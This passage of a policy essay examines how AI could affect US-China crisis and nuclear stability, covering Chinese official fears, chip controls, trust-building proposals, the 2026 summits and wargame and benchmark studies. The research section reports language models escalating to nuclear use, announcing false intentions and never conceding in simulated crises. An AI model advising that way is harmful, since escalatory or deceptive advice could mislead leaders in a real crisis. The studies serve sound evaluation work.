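Chinese officials also fear that AI could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. State security minister Chen Yixin warned in his September 2026 article that hostile uses of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

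The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Chen was especially concerned about "hostile forces" using fake videos, machine-written texts and social media bots to spread political rumours and deepen social divisions. David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese documents, explains that AI could produce persuasive messages that seem to come from many different people, cheaply enough to do it on an industrial scale.

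The Chinese fear that fake videos could be used to help overthrow the Communist Party has no close equivalent in American writing about crises with China. Americans worry about fake videos mostly because they could mislead leaders or the public. During a crisis over Taiwan, an American official might see a fake video of a Chinese general criticising Xi as a nuisance or an intelligence problem. Officials in Beijing might see it as an attempt to overthrow the party and respond much more strongly than Washington expected. If a third party had made the video, both governments could misjudge what was happening.

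Starlink shows how fears about party rule and military stability can overlap. Jiang cites its role in the war in Ukraine and in protests in Iran. China's 2025 white paper opposes using commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' armed conflicts or interfere in their internal affairs. In a crisis, Beijing could see the satellites as both helping Taiwan's forces and bypassing its internet controls.

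American advice can add to these fears. In 2023 CNAS observed that China's leaders wanted AI to help secure the Communist Party's rule, and recommended limiting Chinese progress in AI for "military and repressive purposes". American analysts have a strong case that China uses such technology to monitor and silence its critics, including those abroad. But Chinese officials who see that surveillance as necessary to the party's survival will take the recommendation as a threat to the party.

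In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler acknowledge that the surveillance of dissidents complicates talks about the misuse of AI. They think progress is easier on military AI because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Many Chinese scholars also keep the two subjects apart, and Ding and Jiang's study of crisis stability does not discuss party rule. Qi comes closer to connecting them, arguing that fake videos and news could disrupt either country's public debate and decision-making and so further strain strategic stability.

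### Do technology controls deter or provoke?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at CISS, describes the result as a security dilemma (Xiao, 2025). Xiao argues that Washington adopts export controls, investment screening and blacklists of Chinese companies in the name of its own security, while China sees these measures as an attempt to contain its development and preserve American hegemony. The resulting mistrust leaves less room for talks about AI.

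Chinese officials make the charge more bluntly. In September 2025 Chen accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry, and called this the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang Chenglong, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025). A year later he warned that countries with a lead in AI might use national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards.

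The main American defence of chip controls is that a lead in military AI helps to deter a war over Taiwan. Defenders can also argue that lifting the controls would probably not end China's military AI programme, since Xi called for faster intelligentisation in 2017, five years before the main restrictions. A Chinese reply is that controls aimed at a whole industry reveal hostile intentions as well as slowing the PLA, and that this perceived hostility affects how Beijing interprets every later American move.

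Controls could also affect the timing of a war. In the earlier example, a Chinese leader valued a successful invasion at 100 and a failed one at −150, and so would invade only if the chance of success was above 60%. Suppose that chance is 62% today, which gives invading now an expected value of 5. Without controls, the leader expects the chance to rise to 70%, which would make a later invasion worth 25, so waiting is better. With controls, the leader expects it to fall to 40%, too low to justify invading later, so the leader has to invade now or give up the idea.

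If Chinese leaders think they have only a 50% chance of winning a war today, controls that lower it further make war less likely. The American argument is therefore strongest when deterrence is already secure. If they believed they had a good but shrinking chance of winning, the same controls could be dangerous.

It is also unclear how much of a military lead the controls can preserve. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month lead in the most advanced models can soon disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. Some of the feared uses, such as spotting missile launchers, do not need the most advanced models.

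American policy has also been less consistent than the Chinese account of containment implies. According to NIPP, an American think tank, the Trump administration cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The rule was a Biden-era plan to control exports of AI chips worldwide, and the administration said it "would have stifled American innovation". But the administration had also publicly committed to winning an AI race, so Beijing had little reason to see the decision as a sign of restraint.

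The narrow controls that CNAS prefers would partly address both sides' concerns. A restriction on equipment for a particular weapon would be easier to explain as a military precaution than one affecting chips for hospitals, universities and carmakers. But the most useful chips have both military and civilian uses.

### Whether trust or practical steps should come first

American analysts usually argue that rivals can take practical steps before they trust each other. In the exchange Xiao contributed to, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking the ways an AI-related crisis might begin, so that governments could decide what to regulate first. Stokes and Remler suggest discussing specific cases, such as an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or a collision between two countries' autonomous vessels. If officials had already discussed how such accidents happen, they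 would be less likely to mistake one for a deliberate attack.

Xiao welcomes Sisson's ranking as a starting point for dialogue but calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". A message that a drone has malfunctioned is of little use if the receiving government assumes it is a lie. The American answer is that governments need such arrangements because they distrust each other, and that trust may grow only after a few have worked. Xiao partly accepts this, since the same essay recommends small steps such as sharing best practices in AI safety and keeping official channels open during crises.

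Disagreement over transparency is harder to resolve because openness is riskier for the country with the smaller arsenal. If each country revealed the locations of 50 missile launchers, one with 60 launchers would expose most of its force, while one with 400 would expose only an eighth.

China's secrecy about the size of its arsenal, which Li calls "quantitative ambiguity", protects it less now that the arsenal is larger, and it encourages Americans to plan for the worst. Sharing procedures should be easier. China could say, without revealing where any missile is, that it requires two independent sensors to confirm an attack. But even procedures can expose a weakness, since an enemy that knew exactly which leaders had to approve retaliation could target them first.

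Past exchanges have left both countries wary. Li recounts that in the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site in return, but later refused. In 1999 a congressional committee's Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. Many Chinese experts concluded that Washington might not return their openness, and many in Congress came to see contact with Chinese scientists as a risk to American secrets.

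Chinese writers also want the stronger country to show restraint. According to Jiang, some Chinese experts see a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as a way to address the root of the danger from AI. A government that was sure its missiles would survive could wait until after a nuclear explosion to decide whether to retaliate. It would be under much less pressure to act on a warning, and a false alarm would do far less harm.

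Americans reply that nobody can verify such a pledge. The United States also relies on the threat of nuclear use to help protect allies such as Japan and South Korea, which might feel abandoned if Washington made one. China's pledge would become harder to rely on if China adopted launch on warning, because a false alarm could lead it to fire first by mistake. Jiang's argument also depends on each country having a secure second strike, which again raises the question of whether Washington will accept that China could retaliate.

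Equal standing matters in smaller negotiations too. In July 2024, two researchers at a South Korean institute argued in The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* that earlier American pledges on human control had put Beijing in a delicate position, because it would seem to be accepting Washington's terms if it agreed. They thought chip controls might also have led China to demand more in return. They suggested a possible trade in which the United States would promise full human control of its nuclear targeting and China would promise human involvement in the final decision to launch.

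They considered a formal pact on the subject highly implausible. Four months later, Biden and Xi publicly agreed on human control. Their agreement was not a formal pact, but they made it while the chip controls were still in force and without first settling their wider disputes. It is good evidence that the two countries can take a narrow step before they trust each other, but weaker evidence that China would accept measures requiring it to reveal something about its forces.

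Several Chinese proposals are already practical. Jiang suggests that the two countries promise not to corrupt the data used by each other's nuclear AI, and that they keep nuclear-armed drones out of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Qi wants a communication channel with the limited task of checking whether a reported AI failure is real and whether it is spreading. Each side would quickly report when the problem began, which systems it affected, whether an outsider might have faked it and what the operators were doing to contain it. They could leave questions of blame for later. The reports would reveal little about either arsenal, which makes the idea easier for a weaker country to accept.

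Stokes and Remler answer two objections from Americans who oppose such talks. The first is that negotiating encourages concessions to Beijing. Stokes and Remler reply that officials can also use talks to deliver warnings and so strengthen deterrence. The second is that China will break its promises, as Stokes and Remler say it did after a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. They accept that this record calls for vigilance, but argue that Washington can promote careful behaviour without giving up capabilities because it already has a policy on responsible military AI.

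### Disagreements within each country

Some disagreements within each country are as sharp as those between the two countries. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favors speed while others warn about rushed testing, and Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its Claude model.

On that dispute, Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar in Shanghai, as saying that large language models still have serious weaknesses in predictability, stability and security. His view on this point is closer to that of American advocates of caution than the US defence secretary's is.

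In China, Jia and Wang are confident that nuclear deterrence would hold, but Huang is alarmed. Chinese scholars also differ over whom to blame. Ding and Jiang concentrate on American weapons, while Qi describes a competition in which both countries create risks.

Chinese experts who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about what to negotiate. The larger school, which defines strategic stability broadly, would probably put chip controls, Taiwan and political trust on the agenda. Technical specialists such as Li would focus on missile defence, tracking and launch decisions. American officials who want an early agreement on military AI would find it easier to work with the specialists.

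## Does the evidence support the warnings?

No public record shows AI deciding the outcome of a crisis between nuclear-armed states, so researchers have run wargames, put language models in charge of imaginary countries and studied how people use advice from machines. These experiments give good evidence that language models are unreliable advisers on escalation. They provide much less evidence about what leaders would do with the advice, and very little about whether fear of a rival's AI would lead a government to strike first.

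### A wargame with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, draws on a wargame about a conventional conflict involving autonomous systems. Players used different autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

These two findings may be connected. Letting drones fire without human approval makes a threat more believable, because the rival knows that nobody will hesitate. But without that hesitation, a government may have no time to notice that the rival's move was a mistake or a bluff and stop the attack.

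Wong and colleagues also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. They expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals used in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, autonomous forces could keep fighting after one government had tried to end a clash.

A single wargame can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. If autonomous systems caused escalation in only one game in five, researchers who played once would still have a 20% chance of seeing it. They would also have to repeat the scenario with crewed forces to find out how much difference autonomy made.

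Heath (2023) gives another reason for caution in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*. It is very hard to design a game that rigorously tests both combat and deterrence or escalation control, because games about combat need different information from the others. Wong and colleagues called their report exploratory and recommended more games.

### Language models as national leaders

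Language models can play the same game many times at little cost. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. In each game, a single model controlled all eight countries and chose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack.

The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games that started from a calm world, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

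All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Some games took sudden turns that the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack. From the calm start, it used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, while GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2%, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

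The scoring system made escalation look more common than it was. It added 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. It subtracted only 2 for a step towards peace, so a country that matched every act of posturing with a peaceful gesture would still have a positive score. In games that started calmly, GPT-4 averaged almost 10 points without committing any violent acts. Most of the increases in score between the beginning and end of the games were also too small to rule out chance.

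Rivera and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept. All five models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intentions and could lie about them.

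At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Losing models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear step, but Payne's rules, which occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to simulate an accident, turned it into full nuclear war.

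GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the games with a deadline, Payne told the model that the game would end on a certain turn, when a losing position would become final. The model did not have less time to think, so the result does not directly support warnings about shorter decision times. It is closer to the earlier example of a leader who invades now because the chance of success is falling.

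Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". Some pushed the models towards escalation, for instance with a warning to a rising power that "this opportunity may not come again". Real leaders may surrender to protect their population, but a model playing to win has little reason to do so. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and ran only 21 games across three models and seven scenarios.

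### The claim about DeepSeek

CSIS and the company Scale AI have tested models more simply, with multiple-choice questions about foreign policy. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions.

The researchers tested seven models on the questions: two versions of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2. Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended significantly more escalation than Claude and GPT-4o. The models' advice was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

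In May 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned about Chinese models, "particularly DeepSeek". It reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time in a follow-up study of seven models. DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, had threatened nuclear use most often and were the most likely to advise countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

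The fuller study that appeared in August does not support most of this. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions, five times each. On the escalation questions, models chose between doing nothing further, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | Developer's country | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Questions with the same answer all five times |
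|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | United States | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
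| Qwen3-235B | China | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

DeepSeek recommended nuclear use in less than 1% of its answers, and the American model Gemini recommended it most often. DeepSeek threatened nuclear use in about 20% of its answers, as CSIS had reported, but so did GLM. Qwen made such threats as often as GPT-5.2. All eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, with no significant differences between them.

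Threats of nuclear use appeared in an average of 16% of answers from the four Chinese models, compared with 11% from the American ones. But ERNIE, a Chinese model, had the lowest rate of any model. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to where the models come from.

Inconsistency is a better-supported concern. On average, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and report different answers.

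The advice also depended on the country receiving it. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 12% for China and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the countries have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

None of these questions has a correct answer. In one wartime scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Gemini's answer was that Washington should threaten nuclear retaliation, on the grounds that a nuclear strike would be disproportionate and a conventional response might be too weak. A human adviser might well say the same. Jensen and colleagues have not yet put the questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would be more cautious or consistent.

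All the questions were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A Chinese officer working in Chinese might therefore get different advice.

The 2026 studies' results for GPT-5.2 also seem to conflict. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. A long game gives it more chances to use them, but that explains little of the difference. At its benchmark rate of less than 0.01% per decision, the chance of nuclear use at least once in 30 decisions would be below 0.3%. The difference must come mostly from the set-up, since Payne made the model a leader trying to avoid defeat, whereas the benchmark made it an adviser answering a single question.

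### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, including people from the military, intelligence agencies, government and universities. They divided the experts into 48 teams, each of which advised the American president during a fictional 2026 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels.

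The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second stage, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and that a misfire had killed or injured Chinese militia members. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, while others faced one that wanted to preserve the status quo.

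GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not consistently more aggressive than people. They were more likely to recommend holding fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

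GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. The models behaved much the same whether they were simulating pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated experts agreed with one another too readily. A leader who used such a model to predict how a rival's advisers would argue could get a misleadingly simple picture.

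The human results are at least as relevant to the warnings. The accuracy of the AI weapon and the training of its crew had no detectable effect on the experts' choices, although both should affect how much people trust a weapon. The experts may have ignored warnings about unreliable AI, but the study had only about 24 teams in each group and could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. China's behaviour after the misfire did affect their choices, which suggests that a rival's response to an accident could matter more than the fault that caused it.

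Concern about computer players is older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery (2021), which found that when the American military replaced some human players with computer models, the games became more "rational" but led to more nuclear use. Emery attributed the increase to the computers' lack of moral values and empathy.

### When a model advises and a person decides

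The language-model studies measure only how often models make dangerous recommendations, but a recommendation matters only if it reaches someone with authority and that person accepts it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of crises, staff pass on half of those recommendations, and the leader accepts 10% of the ones they pass on. The model's advice then leads to a nuclear threat in 0.5% of crises. If staff passed on 90% and the leader accepted 30%, the same model's advice would lead to a threat in 2.7% of crises.

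Evidence about the other two comes mostly from outside nuclear crises. Skitka's experiments showed that people sometimes follow faulty automated advice even when better evidence contradicts it. In a 2024 study of national security decisions, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to be overconfident in it.

Military users can also trust machines too little. Horowitz cites a survey in which troops who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

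These studies suggest that trust in machines depends on the user and the task. They do not show how a president or the Central Military Commission would behave with only minutes to decide. Leaders also have advisers who can challenge a recommendation, though that helps less if the advisers all rely on the same software.

A model can influence a decision even if nobody follows its recommendation. If it regularly lists a nuclear threat among the reasonable options, officials may come to see such threats as normal. Jensen and colleagues raise this possibility because the models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use. Their study does not test whether people's views would change.

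There is even less research on the fear that a rival's AI might cause. In early 2023, CSIS designed an experiment using crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience, randomly varying what they knew about how widely a rival great power used AI. Unlike the language-model studies, this approach can separate the effects of fearing a rival's AI from the effects of errors in one's own.

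### The sceptics' case

Horowitz accepts that AI could increase nuclear risk, but argues the effect depends on how a country uses it. An uncrewed submarine carrying nuclear missiles, for example, might stay at sea for months and give a country with few weapons a more secure second strike. But with nobody on board to exercise judgement, it might also be more likely to cause an accident.

He thinks many warnings assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, which gives them a reason not to hand control to software. In 2016, when the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles said he wanted a crew on board, particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so deterrence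 would not necessarily fail if AI made such a defeat faster.

Horowitz also expects experience to correct users' misplaced trust. Some excess distrust could even be useful in the meantime, because an operator who doubts a good warning system is more likely to check an alarm. Horowitz also expects countries with secure second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI.

The last argument is only partly reassuring about the United States and China. If insecure countries take more risks, American software that helps find Chinese missiles could push Beijing towards the risky automation that Horowitz expects secure countries to avoid. A mistake in China's warning system could still endanger the United States, even if Washington were confident in its own forces.

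Experience may also help less with language models than with older machines. Developers often replace the models, and a new version may behave differently from the one that officers have learned to use. The companies behind most of the models in the 2026 studies had released newer ones by the end of that year. Even long peacetime experience with one version might not show officers how it behaves when a country is losing a war, as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines suggests.

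Horowitz argues that AI is most dangerous when it improves at a moderate speed, but recent progress looks closer to the fast case, which he considers safer. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for software to do mathematical research, yet AI models were producing original proofs by 2026. Progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to reliability in a crisis, however, because software can check a proof but not a judgement about whether a rival is bluffing.

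Horowitz himself raises a further objection from "normal accident" theory, which holds that complicated systems with closely connected parts will sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A government could therefore act sensibly and still have an accident. Careful training may make AI safe enough if good planning prevented nuclear war in the past, but adding complicated software is harder to justify if luck played a large part.

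The AI Frontiers analysis makes the simpler argument that leaders will never let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Official statements support this view. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have promised in some form to keep people in control.

One partial counterexample is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected signs of a nuclear attack and could not reach the general staff, it would have transferred launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders may consider automating part of the chain of command, although it did not use modern AI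 and people would still have had a role.

Authoritarian rulers could also have a reason to rely more on machines. Horowitz notes that they often distrust their own officers, and software would let them depend on fewer people who might disobey. In 2017, Kania made a similar point about China's leaders. But the same fear of losing control could make a ruler reject software he does not understand, so it is unclear whether it would lead to more automation or less.

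Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited by Payne, also found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader who wanted to deter an attack might therefore find some automation attractive. Players in RAND's wargame similarly used autonomous settings to show resolve.

The sceptics are probably right, on the evidence so far, that a fully automated launch is unlikely. But that does not refute the warnings about decision support, or the fears about missile tracking, which depend on what a rival's software might find rather than on who gives the order to fire.

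### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 is the most recent real case. Scharre and Depp reported that the Pentagon used AI to plan its operations there, which is good evidence that AI has moved beyond experiments and into preparing real attacks.

It is much harder to tell how much AI contributed to the result. The attackers killed many of Iran's leaders within hours, as Yuan noted, but they also had powerful air forces and extensive intelligence, so the speed of the campaign alone does not show that AI made it faster. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know which targets the software found, how long analysts would have taken without it and how often its suggestions were wrong.

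The war also provides little evidence about inadvertent escalation. The United States and Israel chose to attack, and neither Scharre and Depp's account nor Yuan's suggests that a faulty AI recommendation led them to do so. This is only weak evidence that AI is safe, because governments rarely publish the advice they receive during a war.

The biggest difference from a crisis with China is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. Suppose an attacker finds and destroys 90 of an enemy's 100 missile launchers. The attacker may be willing to accept the damage the remaining ten could do with conventional warheads, but with nuclear warheads they could destroy several cities. Success against Iran therefore does not show that a similar attack on China would work, or that American leaders would risk one.

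Iran's leaders could not respond to the threat of a disarming strike by using nuclear weapons early. The war did not show whether AI-assisted surveillance would make a nuclear-armed government fire first, the danger Chen and Zhu described in 2018, or whether a false warning could set off a nuclear exchange.

The lessons each country draws from the war could still affect a later crisis. American commanders may become too confident in software that has worked only against a much weaker opponent. The speed of the attacks on Iran's leaders also gives Beijing a reason to worry about the safety of its own leaders. If China responded by preparing to launch its missiles sooner, the war would have increased the risk of escalation even if AI had contributed little to the attackers' success.

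## What have the warnings led the two countries to do?

By December 2026, American and Chinese leaders had agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and had promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts in both countries had recommended similar steps for years. But the governments have not published rules for using the channel, and the officials who negotiated it also lead their countries' trade talks.

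### From unofficial talks to specific proposals

Brookings and CISS opened their Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, more than four years before the two governments held talks on AI. Experts at such meetings can try out ideas that officials are not ready to discuss, because they cannot commit their governments to anything.

Differences in vocabulary were an obstacle. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American members explain that the two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand exactly what the other meant. Separate glossaries are easier to produce than a shared one, and they expose disagreements that a compromise definition might hide. But governments making a joint promise eventually need terms that mean the same thing to both.

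In 2025 members of both delegations published essays on governing military AI. In these Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking the ways a crisis might begin, and Xiao put rebuilding trust first. Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao went further in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which came out about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe their main ideas:

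- Only people could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
- AI could never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Energy, finance and healthcare networks would also get some protection (Jiang).
- The two countries would agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy (Jiang).
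- Their armed forces would have a dedicated hotline for AI incidents (Jiang).

Jiang argues for the hotline on the grounds that automated systems can react to each other very quickly. For example, Chinese security software might detect a suspicious connection and disable the server it came from. American software protecting that server could treat this as an attack and retaliate. Within minutes, officers in both countries could be telling their leaders that the other side struck first. A hotline would let one government explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still finding out what had happened.

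Sisson's rule would forbid an AI agent from disabling a nuclear command network on its own initiative. It might still allow a person to send an agent into that network to spy. The defender would still find an intruder and might fear an attack. Banning all entry to these networks would be safer, but each country would have to give up intelligence about the other's nuclear forces.

The rule could also make a real malfunction harder to explain. If Washington had promised that only a person could order a cyberattack on China's nuclear command systems, Chinese leaders who detected one might reasonably conclude that an American had ordered it. Sisson's rule therefore increases the need for Jiang's hotline.

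Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote about them. Chinese arms-control diplomats also have no obvious American counterpart. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles, but in Washington responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

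### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

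The leaders themselves achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Neither country had to change its plans, since neither was known to be preparing to let software make that decision, and the statement gave neither a way to check what the other was doing. It was still useful, because a later leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to break a public promise.

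### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and trade dominated all three meetings. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two produced bodies to manage trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a longer trade truce and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. The trade body came out of the May summit. CSIS had urged the leaders to discuss AI and escalation there, but the specific AI arrangements date from September.

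The weekend before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other. China's Commerce Ministry described the conversation as the first about AI in the two countries' trade talks.

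The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports two measures: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same measures a day later. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the Chinese one has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI".

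Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to do the same, although China's announcement did not say so. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, an ordinary image-recognition program that mistook a lorry for a missile launcher could not cause an "SI incident". The officials who negotiated the deal are unlikely to read the term this narrowly, but someone interpreting the deal during a crisis years later might.

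Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

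- People should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are different commitments. If an American commander orders 100 drones to defend Taiwan's coast and lets them choose their own targets, the operation meets the third description because a person launched it. It does not meet the first, because nobody is involved in each decision to fire. The Pentagon's rules allow some weapons to select and attack targets, so Washington probably means something close to the third. A war was never likely to start with a major operation that nobody had approved.

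China's account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and wants it to remain under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is compatible with China's earlier positions. But the evidence for that agreement is an American official's interview, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024.

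It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor the reported parts of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of building a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it. His remarks on the relationship covered trade, drugs, illegal migration, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, which fits the broader Chinese meaning of strategic stability. The plan might include rules for military AI, but the phrase does not imply that it will.

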